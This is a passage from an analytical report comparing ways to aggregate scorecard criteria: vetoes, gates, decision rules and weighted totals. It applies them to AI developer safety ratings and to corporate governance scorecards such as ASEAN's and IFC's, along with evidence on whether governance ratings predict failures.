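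So every level 1 requirement is a gate for all the higher levels. The order of the requirements affects the result much as weights affect a total. If the assessor moved security to level 3 and outside testing to level 2, A would rise to level 2 without changing anything. Easy requirements usually come first so that companies have somewhere to start, but they are not always the ones that matter most for safety.

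### Outranking methods with a veto

An assessor may want to weight most provisions by importance but also let a terrible result on any one of them decide the outcome. ELECTRE, a family of methods developed since the 1960s, does both. The name is a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing reality". These are called outranking methods because they test whether one option is at least as good as another. *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2020) describes the variant that sorts options into categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

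The assessor first writes down a profile, a list of scores p_i that marks the border of acceptable performance. In the simpler version of the method, a company is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

1. The weights of the provisions on which x_i ≥ p_i − q_i add up to at least λ.
2. On no provision does x_i fall short of p_i by more than v_i.

The number q_i is a shortfall too small to matter, and λ is the required majority, between 0.5 and 1. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) defines the veto threshold v_i as the largest shortfall that the assessor will tolerate.

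With a profile of 0.75 on all five provisions, q = 0.1, v = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, Developer A reaches the profile on four provisions, which gives it a majority of 0.8. But its security score is 0.75 short, so the veto applies and A is unacceptable. Developer B is only 0.05 short on each provision, so all five count in its favour and B is acceptable. B fails under a weighted total, which adds up the five small shortfalls that ELECTRE disregards. If the assessor set q to 0, no provision would count in B's favour and it would fail under ELECTRE too.

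A fuller version of the method makes the veto gradual. Let C be the weight of the provisions in the company's favour, with partial credit for small shortfalls. Each provision also has an opposition score d_i, which rises from 0 to 1 as the shortfall grows towards the veto threshold. The credibility of the claim that the company reaches the profile is C, multiplied by (1 − d_i)/(1 − C) for every provision where d_i exceeds C. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with three equally weighted criteria scored from 0 to 10, a profile of 8, 7 and 5, and a required credibility of 0.6. Opposition begins at a shortfall of 2 and becomes a veto at 4. An option with scores of 7, 6 and 2 has a credibility of 0.67 and is acceptable. If its last score drops to 1.5, the opposition reaches 0.75 and the credibility falls to 0.5, so the option no longer meets the profile, even though the shortfall is still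 below the veto threshold.

*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) shows how a veto can change a comparison between two options. Option 1 scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4 on four criteria, and option 2 scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. With equal weights, option 1 has the higher average, 8.125 to 8.100, because its three leads of at most 1.2 points together outweigh a deficit of 3.1 on the fourth criterion. With a veto threshold of 3, that deficit prevents option 1 from counting as at least as good as option 2. Option 1's lead is also fragile, because option 2 would have the higher average if its third score rose from 7.3 to 7.5.

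In these methods, a provision's weight is how much it counts towards the majority, not how much its score can make up for a low score elsewhere, so an assessor can use weights to express importance. The provisions don't need a common scale, because the assessor compares each score only with the profile's value for the same provision.

When ELECTRE is used to compare companies with each other, adding or removing one company can change the order of two others, and A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Sorting companies against a fixed profile avoids both problems. In 2010, Figueira and colleagues advised against ELECTRE methods for anyone who needs a score for each option, because they knew of no convincing way to derive one. *Electre-Score* (2019) proposes a scoring method based on outranking and vetoes. An assessor still has to choose a profile, a majority and up to three thresholds for each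 provision, and a company that fails may find it hard to understand why.

### If-then rules in place of a formula

An assessor can also state the verdicts as rules in ordinary language. Bouyssou and colleagues show that such rules are sometimes equivalent to a method that uses weights, thresholds and vetoes. In their full example, which has two profiles and scores in half points, twelve sets of minimum scores replace all three and give exactly the same verdicts. An option is acceptable if it reaches all the minimums in at least one set, for instance 7, 6 and 2.

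For the two developers, three rules would be enough:

- If security is below 0.5, the developer fails.
- If security is at least 0.5 and the total is at least 0.75, the developer passes.
- If security is at least 0.5 and the total is below 0.75, the developer must improve and apply again.

A fails under the first rule and B has to improve under the third. Each company can see which condition decided its result.

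Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules*, use a computer to derive such rules from cases already classified. An "at-least" rule guarantees a minimum class to every case that meets its conditions. An "at-most" rule sets a maximum class, and so works like a cap. For example, the researchers sorted 193 countries into four classes by their Human Development Index scores and found that 17 at-least and 14 at-most rules could explain every classification. Brazil is guaranteed at least the second-highest class because its expected schooling is at least 14.6 years and its income per head is at least $10,297. It cannot be in the top class because its income per head is no more than $14,778.

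Rules derived from examples may give different results from the formula behind those examples. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use after brain injuries, adds up scores for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). A total of 13 or more means a mild injury, 9 to 12 a moderate one and 8 or less a severe one. From 21 invented patients, Corrente and colleagues obtained a minimal set of seven rules. One rule classes a patient as severe if the movement score is 2 or lower, and another classes a patient as mild if the speech score is 5. A patient with 4 for eye opening, 5 for speech and 2 for movement would meet both conditions, but the scale gives this patient 11 points, a moderate injury. The 21 examples included no such patient, so the rules were not corrected for this case.

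Rules can conflict or leave gaps. In the researchers' example of classifying shares, one share could belong to either of the two lowest classes, and another had to be in at least class 3 and at most class 1. They propose a procedure that removes such contradictions. An assessor who writes rules by hand should test them on every combination of levels before scoring anyone. Five provisions with three levels each have 243 combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

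### What these rules cost

All of these rules except the minimum rule can turn a small difference in one provision's score into a large difference in the result. Suppose the assessor caps the overall score at 0.60 if security is below 0.5, and a developer has full marks on the other four provisions. The developer gets 0.60 overall with 0.49 for security, but 0.90 with 0.50. A pass mark on a total also creates a jump, but only in the verdict, not in the score.

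A cap that rises with the security score removes the jump. Suppose the assessor limits every result to 0.5 + s/2, where s is the security score. The limit reaches the pass mark of 0.75 when s is 0.5, so no developer with a lower security score can pass. A developer with full marks elsewhere gets 0.745 with a security score of 0.49 and 0.75 with a score of 0.50. The verdict still changes between these two results, as any pass mark requires, but the published scores are almost the same. Developer A gets 0.50, and B keeps its 0.70.

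Gates also give no credit for progress below the threshold. If A spends heavily on security and raises its score from 0 to 0.4, it still fails a gate of 0.5, and a manager may conclude that the money was wasted. Under the rising cap, A's result would go from 0.50 to 0.70. Under the minimum rule, a company with two equally bad scores gains nothing until it has improved both. But a gate does stop a developer with an unsecured model from passing by writing more policy documents.

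Readers learn little from a strict rule when nearly every company fails it. If each company has an 80% chance of meeting any one threshold, and the chances are independent, only about 11% of companies will meet all ten thresholds in a set of ten. In the SaferAI ratings, the best of the twelve companies got 34% overall, so every company must have scored below 50% on at least one criterion, and all twelve would fail a rule requiring at least 50% on each. That result might be correct, and a regulator who grants permits may need to know it, but it wouldn't help an investor choose among the companies. The investor would learn more from the total scores.

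The minimum rule also requires the assessor to compare scores across provisions to find a company's lowest, so the arbitrary number given to a level such as "partial" can determine which provision sets the result. Gates avoid this weakness because they compare each score only with a threshold on its own scale.

### Errors at the gate

Every assessment contains mistakes, and gates make some of them decisive. Suppose a company meets the standard on k gated provisions, and the assessor wrongly fails it on each with probability p. If the errors are independent, the company gets through all the gates with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one false fail is therefore:

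1 − (1 − p)^k

| Number of gates | False fails if p is 5% | False fails if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

An assessor who judges each of ten gates correctly 95% of the time will fail two in five fully compliant companies. To reduce that share to 5%, the assessor would have to be wrong only about once in 200 judgements on each gate.

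These figures hold only if errors on different provisions are independent. If one strict reviewer judges all ten provisions, mistakes tend to fall on the same companies and the overall rate is lower, down to 5% if the errors always occur together. The overall rate can never exceed k × p, which is 50% here. The value of p also varies by company. A company far above a threshold will almost never fail by mistake, while one exactly at the threshold will fail about half the time if errors are equally likely in either direction.

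Averaging is less likely than a set of gates to fail a compliant company because of scoring errors. Suppose the scores on ten provisions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a company's true score on each is 0.165 above the threshold. The company has a 5% chance of failing each gate, and so a 40% chance of failing at least one. If the assessor instead averages the ten scores and uses the same threshold as a pass mark, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.032 and the company's chance of failing is below one in a million.

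Now suppose a second company is 0.165 below the threshold on one provision and 0.165 above it on the other nine. It passes all ten gates only if the assessor makes a mistake on the provision it fails and none on the others, which happens about 3% of the time. Its true average is 0.13 above the pass mark, so it passes on the average almost every time. If the failed provision is critical, all of these passes are false, and averaging produces far more of them than ten gates do.

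Random errors also lower the minimum rule's result, because the lowest of several measured scores is likely to be an underestimate. Developer B's true score is 0.7 on all five provisions. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, its lowest measured score will be about 0.58 on average, or about 0.55 with ten provisions at the same true score. Adding provisions therefore lowers the expected result even if the company is equally good on the new ones.

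### Reducing false fails

The simplest remedy is to have few gates. Going from ten to three cuts the chance of a false fail from 40% to 14%, and the assessor can still count the other seven provisions toward the total. With ten gates, requiring two failures for an overall fail would reduce the chance to about 9%. But then a company could leave its model unsecured and still pass, which is what a gate is supposed to prevent.

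Adding a second assessor helps more. If a company fails a gate only when two independent assessors both say so, the rate of false failures drops from 5% to 0.25% per gate, and to about 2.5% across ten gates. This rule also produces more false passes. If each assessor overlooks a real failure 5% of the time, at least one will overlook it almost 10% of the time, and the company will pass. Two assessors who read the same misleading document are not independent, so the true gain will be smaller.

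Appeals let a company correct an assessor's mistake with evidence the assessor did not have. If appeals reverse four out of five false fails, p falls from 5% to 1%, and the rate for ten gates falls to about 10%. But companies appeal only when they fail, so appeals don't correct false passes, and they create new ones whenever a company wins an appeal against a justified fail.

Sometimes the assessor lacks the evidence to decide whether a company passes, as the Future of Life Institute did on the protection of model weights. Recording the result as "unknown" is more accurate than a fail, which would punish some well-protected companies, or a pass, which would make the gate meaningless. An "unknown" needs consequences, because otherwise a company that expects to fail would do better by staying silent. A regulator can refuse permission until the company provides evidence, and a rating body can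 cap the company's published total until the question is settled.

### How little anyone has compared the rules

The calculations above rely on assumed error rates, and few studies have directly tested whether gates or totals classify better in practice. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring how competently people use generative AI, with a view to assessing workers. None compared gates with weighted totals for placing workers, and the review could not estimate how often either would misclassify someone. Verí proposes testing gates, arguing that a good knowledge score should not offset giving an AI tool permission to change files during a task that only requires reading them. Before anyone uses these gates for important decisions, Verí wants researchers to justify the thresholds, establish that assessors score consistently, examine false passes and false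 fails, and check whether the gates improve on simpler rules.

Yocarini (2019) devotes a chapter of *Testing in Higher Education* to comparing the accuracy of various compensatory rules for making decisions about students who have taken several tests. Universities have thousands of students to study, whereas an assessor of frontier AI developers has about a dozen companies and would also need an independent way of knowing which of them really meet the standard. Until somebody collects such evidence, the assessor has to estimate the error rates and decide how much worse a false pass would be than a false fail.

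## How do corporate governance scorecards treat legal duties and voluntary recommendations?

Assessors of corporate governance have long combined legal duties and voluntary recommendations in one score. By 2013, Thailand had used a governance scorecard for more than ten years, according to IFC's *Corporate Governance Scorecard 2011*, a review of Mongolian companies. Designers of such scorecards disagree about how to treat a company that breaks the law but does well on everything else. Under the ASEAN Corporate Governance Scorecard, the company loses some points, whereas under IFC's progression matrix it cannot reach even the lowest level.

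### How the ASEAN scorecard reaches its total

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) scorecard rates corporate governance at the largest listed companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. ASEAN securities regulators first applied it in 2011, with support from the Asian Development Bank, to raise governance standards and attract investors. They revised it in 2023 to match the latest G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, the main international standard, and assessors first used the new version for the 2024 assessment.

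Level 1 has 149 questions in four parts and is worth up to 100 points.

| Part of Level 1 | Questions | Points | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and equitable treatment of shareholders | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Sustainability and resilience | 22 | 15 | 0.68 |
| Disclosure and transparency | 34 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Responsibilities of the board | 63 | 40 | 0.63 |

A company's score for a part is the share of applicable questions it satisfies, multiplied by the maximum points for that part. If two of the 22 sustainability questions do not apply to a company and it satisfies 18 of the other 20, it gets 18/20 of the 15 points for sustainability, or 13.5.

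The designers weighted the parts by importance, but every question within a part counts equally. For example, a company earns 0.63 points for having an independent chair and the same for giving directors their papers at least five business days before a meeting, although an independent chair is surely harder to achieve and matters more.

Level 2 adds up to 30 points for 18 bonus items and deducts up to 69 for 26 penalty items. Bonus items include giving shareholders 28 days' notice of the annual meeting and letting them vote electronically. Penalty items cover regulatory breaches and poor practices that Level 1 does not capture. The total is the Level 1 score plus bonuses minus penalties, so the maximum is 130. A company with at least 97.5 points, or 75% of the maximum, earns the label "ASEAN Asset Class".

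A national body in each country scores up to 100 companies, chosen by market value, from public documents in English. Assessors from other countries then check the top 35 companies in each country and every company with a preliminary score of at least 75%. The second check makes a false pass less likely. A company outside the top 35 that the national body wrongly scores just below 75% gets no individual check. It benefits only if the foreign assessors find that the national body misread a question, because the body must then correct that question for every company.

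The latest assessment (2024) covered 569 companies, of which 250 (44%) reached the Asset Class. The average total was 91.28 points. Thailand had the highest national average at 103.83, followed by Malaysia at 102.02, Singapore at 98.37, the Philippines at 89.27, Indonesia at 84.41 and Vietnam at 60.15.

The regional average was 3.30 points higher than in 2021, but almost two thirds of the increase came from Level 2. The average Level 1 score rose by only 1.22 points, and the median fell from 82.88 to 82.66. The new questions were stricter, so companies' core practices may have improved more than these scores did.

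### What happens to legal duties

The designers have removed legal duties shared by all six countries from the score. Assessors record these duties in an appendix as "default items" and may still flag evidence that a company has not complied. Leaving these duties out hardly affects the ranking of companies that obey the law, but a company that breaks one of these laws loses no Level 1 points. The breach lowers its total only if a penalty item also covers it.

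Practices that are compulsory in only some countries remain in Level 1. In Malaysia, for example, assessors treat 14 of the 30 questions on shareholders' rights as default items. If they credit these automatically, a Malaysian company starts with 9.33 of the 20 points for that part. A company in a country with weaker laws could earn the same points by adopting the practices voluntarily. Investors can use the score to see what each company does, but not whether it would do so without a legal duty.

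Other breaches of law appear as penalties. The edition in use from 2017 to 2021 had 25 penalty items, of which five dealt directly with breaches of laws, regulations or listing rules:

- a conviction for insider trading in the past three years
- a breach of the rules on deals with related parties in the past three years
- a violation of labour, consumer, insolvency, commercial, competition or environmental law
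- a regulator's sanction for announcing important events late
- a breach of listing rules other than those on disclosure.

The current edition still penalises insider-trading convictions. Most other items in the earlier list concerned auditors' opinions, control of the company and the composition of its board.

The item on labour, environmental and other laws covers a very wide range of conduct and, as worded, does not distinguish a small fine for late paperwork from a spill that poisons a river. Assessors look for breaches in annual reports, company announcements and news coverage, so an undiscovered breach does not lower a company's score.

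A company can also lose points for conduct that the law allows. In 2022 Malaysia's stock exchange limited independent directors to 12 years in office, but the ASEAN scorecard penalises a company whose independent directors have served more than nine years, or two five-year terms where that is longer. A Malaysian company with an independent director in their eleventh year therefore obeys the binding rule but still gets a penalty. The scorecard's designers may be right that such a director is no longer independent enough, but a penalty does not always mean that a company has broken a binding rule.

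### Can bonus points offset a sanction?

Bonus points can offset a penalty for a regulatory sanction because both go into the same total. The 18 bonus items are worth 30 points, an average of 1.67 each, and the 26 penalties deduct 69 points, an average of 2.65 each. Two average bonus items therefore more than offset an average penalty. A company convicted of insider trading could regain points by letting shareholders vote electronically and giving them longer notice of meetings, although neither practice is related to insider trading.

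A company reaches the Asset Class if

L + B − P ≥ 97.5

where L is its Level 1 score, B its bonus points and P its penalties. A company with full marks on Level 1 and all the bonus points has 130, so it can lose 32.5 points and still qualify. That is about as much as 12 average penalties. Without any bonus points it has only 100, and a single average penalty would take it below the threshold. The bonus section therefore gives well-run companies most of their room for penalties.

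Suppose two companies apply for the label. Company X loses 5 points for a past sanction, while Company Y has no sanctions and better core practices.

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 85 | 95 |
| Bonus | 20 | 0 |
| Penalties | −5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 (Asset Class) | 95 (not Asset Class) |

X would lose the label only if its penalties exceeded 7.5 points.

The only published condition for the Asset Class is the total, so no single item disqualifies a company. A company could in theory score zero on disclosure and still reach 105 points, although in practice a company that published nothing would also lose points elsewhere. Only the part on the board is large enough for a zero to block the label, because the other parts and the bonus add up to 90 points, which is below the required total. In the earlier formula, the board has a weight of 40/130, or 0.31, which is above the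 required 0.25.

Of the 100 Indonesian companies that assessors scored in 2024, 75 had at least one penalty, but none lost more than 10 points in total. Common reasons included directors who had served too long and chairs or chief executives who had missed the annual meeting. No company had a recent insider-trading conviction. Most of these penalties are minor, so disqualifying three quarters of the companies for them would be excessive. A serious crime is a different matter, but the formula handles it in the same way, apart from the number of points deducted.

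The balance between bonuses and penalties has changed a great deal since the first assessment.

| Assessment | Maximum bonus | Maximum penalty | Average net Level 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17 | 90 | −0.66 |
| 2013 | 42 | 53 | 3.92 |
| 2014 | 28 | 50 | 2.98 |
| 2015 | 26 | 59 | 2.94 |
| 2017 | 30 | 67 | 3.32 |
| 2019 | 30 | 67 | 6.57 |
| 2021 | 30 | 67 | 9.42 |
| 2024 | 30 | 69 | 11.51 |

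In 2012 a company could lose more than five points for every bonus point available, compared with 2.3 today. The maximum bonus and penalty have hardly changed since 2017, but the average net score has more than tripled. Companies have learned to collect bonus points, avoid penalties or both. The average Level 1 score is 79.77, so a typical company needs almost 18 net points from Level 2 to reach the Asset Class. This makes the bonus items close to a requirement for the label.

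There is a reasonable case for deducting points instead of disqualifying companies. The regulators want to encourage improvement, and a company that could not qualify for three years after a conviction would have less reason to improve anything else. Deductions also let assessors record many small faults without treating each as decisive. But the list of Asset Class companies is alphabetical and gives only names and countries, so an investor who relies on it cannot tell which companies earned the label despite a penalty. Capping scores just below 97.5 for a few serious offences would solve this without changing any other company's result.

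### Legal compliance as the first level

The IFC uses a progression matrix to evaluate companies and help them improve. It covers six areas: commitment to good governance, the board, internal controls, disclosure, the treatment of minority shareholders, and relations with other stakeholders. It has versions for six kinds of company, including listed companies, family firms and banks. Each version has four cumulative levels.

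| Level | What a company must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Meet the requirements of national legislation |
| 2. Intermediate | Meet level 1 and take extra steps towards good practice |
| 3. Good international practice | Meet levels 1 and 2, comply with good international standards and contribute to better practice nationally |
| 4. Leadership | Meet levels 1 to 3, follow international best practice and have public recognition as a leader |

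A company must therefore comply with national law to reach any level, whatever voluntary practices it has adopted. If an assessor applies the matrix strictly, a company that illegally abuses its minority shareholders fails level 1 in that area, even if it has an excellent voting system and a well-run annual meeting.

The drawback is that all legal duties become gates, even trivial ones. On a strict reading, a company that files one form late has not met the requirements of national legislation and falls below level 1. An assessor would probably overlook the late form, but would then need a rule for deciding which breaches matter. The ASEAN scorecard does not face this problem in the same way because it can deduct a few points for a small breach.

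Level 1 also means different things in different countries. Where the law requires independent directors and an audit committee, a company needs both to reach level 1, while a company elsewhere might need neither. The IFC acknowledges that its provisions follow international practice, not local law, and that users may have to adapt them. Level 3 is easier to compare across countries because it refers to international standards.

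The matrix is more useful for diagnosing a company's governance than for ranking companies. A company might be at level 3 for its board and level 1 for its treatment of minority shareholders, and the IFC gives no formula for combining the two. An investor who wanted a single result would have to choose an aggregation rule.

### National scorecards and the legal minimum

A country that builds its own scorecard has to decide how much credit to give a company that does no more than obey the law. In 2014 the IFC published guidance on building scorecards as a supplement to its toolkit on governance codes. The guidance describes several approaches to scoring, based on the experience of users in different countries, and explains how to adapt a scorecard to local circumstances and governance frameworks.

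The supplement is for investors, regulators who monitor how well companies follow a code, companies and banks looking for gaps in their own practices, and business associations evaluating their members. A regulator wants to see breaches of law separately because it may have to act on them, but an investor comparing companies learns more from practices that go beyond the law.

Mongolia's first scorecard gives more weight to going beyond the law. The IFC worked on it with the country's financial regulator and a local governance centre. The 2013 review covered the 20 largest listed companies, which made up 89.7% of the stock market's value, and used information about 2011. Assessors judged the companies on 123 questions in five areas: shareholders' rights, equal treatment of shareholders, the role of other stakeholders, disclosure, and the board.

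The scorecard's designers drew their questions from the OECD's principles, Mongolian laws and the national governance code. They set their benchmark above the legal minimum because they wanted companies to adopt higher standards. They believed that a company that lists its shares takes on a public obligation to obey the law and to aim for good practice beyond it.

The scorecard covers both legal duties and practices that no law required, so the companies' average score of 27.5% is not the share of legal duties they met. A company could obey every law and still get a low score, or break an important law and make up the lost points with good voluntary practices. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would need a separate result for the questions that reflect binding law.

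The average was 50.7% for shareholders' rights and 29.7% for equal treatment. Both are above the overall average of 27.5%, so the other three areas must have averaged less than that. The IFC concludes that legislation had driven governance in Mongolia, since laws usually influence these two areas more than the others. That is plausible, but questions on shareholders' rights may simply have been easier to satisfy or to check from public documents. Comparing compulsory and voluntary practices within each area would provide better evidence.

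An area of the ASEAN assessment can be heavily regulated even if it has no default items. Malaysian companies earned 90% of the points for shareholders' rights, where almost half the questions are default items, and 92% for sustainability, where none are. Rules seem to have contributed to the sustainability score, because the Malaysian stock exchange had strengthened its requirements for sustainability reporting.

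The timing of a review can also make the legal minimum unclear. Mongolia's 1999 company law applied in 2011, but parliament adopted a stricter one that October, and the scorecard's designers consulted both. A practice that was voluntary for most of the review period could be compulsory by the time assessors judged it.

One way to score legal compliance and good practice together is to give 0 on a question for breaking the law, 1 for meeting the legal minimum and 2 for going well beyond it. A company that only meets the legal minimum on every question then scores 50% overall, but so does a company that breaks the law on half the questions and goes well beyond it on the other half. An assessor could distinguish the two companies by publishing the number of zeros next to the total.

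### How to score an explanation

Comply-or-explain codes make scoring harder still, because companies sometimes have good reasons for departing from a recommendation. Suppose a code recommends that every board have a separate nomination committee, and a company with only four directors explains that its whole board chooses new members. An assessor could count this as compliance, give partial credit or count it as a failure.

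The choice affects the score even when a company departs from only a few recommendations. For example, a company might be scored on a part with 22 questions together worth 15 points, like the ASEAN scorecard's part on sustainability. It satisfies 18 questions, gives good reasons for departing from two recommendations and ignores two others.

| Treatment of the two explained departures | Calculation | Score |
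|---|---|---|
| Count as compliance | 20/22 × 15 | 13.64 |
| Leave out as not applicable | 18/20 × 15 | 13.50 |
| Half credit | 19/22 × 15 | 12.95 |
| Count as failure | 18/22 × 15 | 12.27 |

The argument for giving explained departures full credit is that the code lets companies choose. Its drafters wrote the recommendations for a typical company and expected some companies to have good reasons for departing from them. If assessors deduct points for every departure, companies will protect their scores by adopting practices that do not suit them. The objection to full credit is that a company can write a standard paragraph for each departure and score the same as one that follows the recommendations.

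Item C.2.6 of the *ASEAN Corporate Governance Scorecard* gives full credit to a company whose annual report either confirms full compliance with the national governance code or identifies and explains each departure from it. When all 34 disclosure questions apply, a company earns the same 0.74 points whether it follows the whole code or departs from much of it with reasons.

Those who would count an explained departure from a code as a failure argue that a governance score should describe how a company is run. If the chief executive also chairs the board, nobody independent leads the supervision of management, however good the company's explanation. Counting only the practice also makes it easier to compare companies across countries, whose codes may recommend different things. The ASEAN questions on specific board practices work this way. A company without an independent chair does not satisfy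 the question about having one, and its reasons earn it credit only under C.2.6.

Partial credit for an explanation is a compromise. An explanation is worth more than silence because shareholders can use it to challenge the board, but it may leave the original risk in place. Half credit is also somewhat arbitrary. To apply it consistently, assessors would have to agree on what makes an explanation good, for example that it refers to the company's own circumstances and describes what the company does instead. They are more likely to disagree about this than about whether a committee exists.

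The ASEAN scorecard as a whole gives a form of partial credit, because it scores the practice and the explanation as separate questions. If a company departs from one board recommendation and explains why, it loses 0.63 points for the practice but keeps 0.74 for the explanation. If it doesn't explain, it loses 1.37 points. With ten departures, it loses 6.3 points if it explains them all and 7.1 if it leaves any unexplained, so a company that leaves one unexplained gains nothing on the explanation question by explaining the other nine.

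Separate questions about compliance and explanation are better than a single mark for "comply or explain", because a reader can see both what a company does and whether it has been open about it. But the explanation is worth little in the score, even though it is the mandatory part wherever a listing rule backs the code. In the edition of the scorecard that applied from 2017 to 2021, the penalty for breaking listing rules excluded disclosure rules, so a company that failed to explain a departure from the code could break a binding rule and lose less than one point.

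## Do corporate governance scores predict failures?

Letting bonus points offset a legal breach would matter little if companies with high governance scores rarely got into trouble. Researchers have compared these scores with companies' later market value, profits, lawsuits and accounting corrections, and found mostly weak links. Many of the studies use market value as the outcome, which can be high even when a company is about to fail.

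### Six provisions out of 24

In 2003 the economists Gompers, Ishii and Metrick built an index from 24 equally weighted provisions, mostly defences against takeovers, and reported that it predicted the value and performance of American companies. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, asked which of the 24 mattered. They singled out six:

- staggered boards, where only some directors stand for election each year
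- limits on shareholders' power to amend bylaws
- poison pills, which make a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs in a takeover
- supermajority requirements for mergers
- supermajority requirements for changes to the company's charter.

Companies with more of these provisions had lower market values. Between 1990 and 2003 they also had large negative abnormal returns, meaning that their shares did much worse than a standard model predicted. The other 18 provisions showed no such link.

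If Bebchuk and colleagues are right, 18 of the 24 provisions in the original index, carrying three quarters of its weight, had nothing to do with company value. If all 24 vary equally and independently across companies, the correlation between the full index and a count of the six that matter is only 0.5.

Other researchers disagree about which provisions to keep. Black and Yurtoglu's *Corporate Governance Indices and Construct Validity* describes two rival subsets of the 24 provisions. One consists of the 18 that Bebchuk and colleagues discarded, and both predict how likely a company is to be taken over. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) summarises an article that disputes the evidence for the remaining six as well.

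These results conflict partly because the researchers studied different outcomes. A provision can be irrelevant to market value and still affect takeovers. An assessor who wants to base weights or gates on evidence must therefore first decide which failure to prevent. Market value is a poor proxy for most critical failures, because a company that hides a fraud may be highly valued until someone discovers it.

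### Four commercial ratings against later failures

*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested whether four commercial governance ratings of American companies, as of December 31, 2005, were linked to five outcomes. Two were failures: restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, and class-action lawsuits. The other three were return on assets, market value relative to assets, and risk-adjusted share returns.

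The researchers counted 419 restatements, affecting about 6% of the companies, and 191 lawsuits over two years, affecting 3.5%. They ran each test with and without controls such as company size and debt.

| Rating | How the rater reaches it | Companies | Link with restatements | Link with lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGR (Audit Integrity) | Statistical analysis, mainly of accounting data | 6,714 | Fewer at higher scores | Fewer at higher scores |
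| CGQ (Institutional Shareholder Services) | 64 variables, weighted by their correlation with risk and past performance | 5,059 | None | None after controls |
| GMI (GovernanceMetrics International) | Hundreds of factual questions, weighted by investor interest | 1,565 | Fewer at higher scores | Fewer at higher scores, but only after controls |
| TCL (The Corporate Library) | Analysts' judgement of four areas | 1,906 | None | None after controls |

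CGQ, perhaps the best-known of the four, had almost no predictive power, although its makers said they had run more than 4,000 statistical tests to build it. Daines and colleagues suspect, without direct evidence, that raters may tune their weights to fit past performance, which would not help predict the future. AGR did best overall, but it mainly measures accounting risk, so its success is little evidence of whether scoring companies on governance provisions can predict failures.

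The GMI results show how useful a modest statistical link is in practice. The researchers estimated the probability of a restatement for each of 1,489 companies, 108 of which restated their accounts, and flagged the companies above 10%. They did this once with financial controls alone and once with the GMI rating added.

| | Controls alone | Controls plus GMI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged companies | 98 | 240 |
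| Flagged, and restated | 11 | 28 |
| Flagged, but did not restate | 87 | 212 |
| Not flagged, but restated | 97 | 80 |

Adding GMI caught 17 more restating companies and wrongly flagged 125 more sound ones. An investor would gain from this only if missing a restatement costs more than seven times as much as avoiding a sound company by mistake. For lawsuits, adding AGR caught 9 more companies and wrongly flagged 28 more, which is a better ratio. In both tests the researchers used the same companies to build the model and to check it, so the ratings would probably do worse on new companies.

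Adding GMI lowered the share of companies that the model classified correctly from 88% to 80%. However, a model that flagged no companies would have been right about 93% of the time, because restatements are uncommon. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way to judge a score meant to detect rare failures. Most flags were also false because restatements are rare, and even with GMI, only 12% of flagged companies restated their accounts. If restatements were ten times rarer and the model flagged the same shares of restating and non-restating companies, about one flagged company in 80 would restate.

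The ratings were no better at predicting performance. A one-standard-deviation rise in AGR was associated with a 2.6 percentage point higher return on assets, but the difference shrank to about half a point when the researchers controlled for the previous year's return. The results for market value depended on the statistical method. *Rating the ratings* (2010), the journal version by Daines and colleagues, concludes that commercial rankings do not provide useful information for shareholders.

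A restatement is also an imperfect sign of bad governance. As Daines and colleagues point out, a company needs some working controls to discover that its accounts were wrong. A company with worse controls might never correct its accounts, and a high governance score for it would then be counted as accurate.

### Hints about gates in the same data

The Corporate Library's grades came close to a non-compensatory rule, under which a strong board could not make up for dangerous accounting. A company got an A or B only if analysts saw no significant risk in any of the four areas. A significant risk in one area meant a C, and risks in two or more meant a D. The grades still did not predict restatements in the main results, although the introduction to the 2008 draft reports a very modest ability to do so.

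This is weak evidence against gates, because the four ratings differed in far more than their aggregation rules. The Corporate Library used different evidence from its rivals and relied on analysts' judgement. It also counted a risk in executive pay as heavily as one in accounting. Its separate accounting score did predict restatements, which suggests that the overall grade lost information about the area most relevant to them. However, CGQ's audit score did not predict restatements, so a narrow score is not always better.

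The share returns give some support for paying attention to the lowest scores. Companies in the lowest tenth of AGR scores earned 0.86% a month less than the risk model predicted. The top tenth earned 0.21% more and the middle 80% earned 0.12% more. An investor would have gained more from avoiding the worst companies than from distinguishing good companies from very good ones. A pass mark on the total score can screen out the worst companies, though a company that passes may still have a critical failure.

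### High scorers that collapsed

Rating firms have used famous collapses to advertise their products. According to Daines and colleagues, The Corporate Library claimed to have identified the boards of Enron, WorldCom, HealthSouth and several other companies as likely to encounter problems, while most rival systems gave them generally high marks. Institutional Shareholder Services claimed that its ratings could have helped investors avoid the losses at Enron and WorldCom. The Corporate Library had an obvious interest in making its claim, which does not include the rivals' scores or the dates of their ratings. The claim therefore does not establish that any of these companies had a high score shortly before it failed.

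Even a well-documented failure of a high-scoring company would show only that a high score does not guarantee survival. To learn whether high scorers fail less often, a researcher also needs to count the high scorers that survived and the low scorers that failed. In the GMI test, the model flagged 28 of the companies that restated their accounts and missed 80, so individual cases could be chosen to support or criticize it. The restatement rates are more informative, at 11.7% for flagged companies and 6.4% for the others.

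### Do the indices measure governance?

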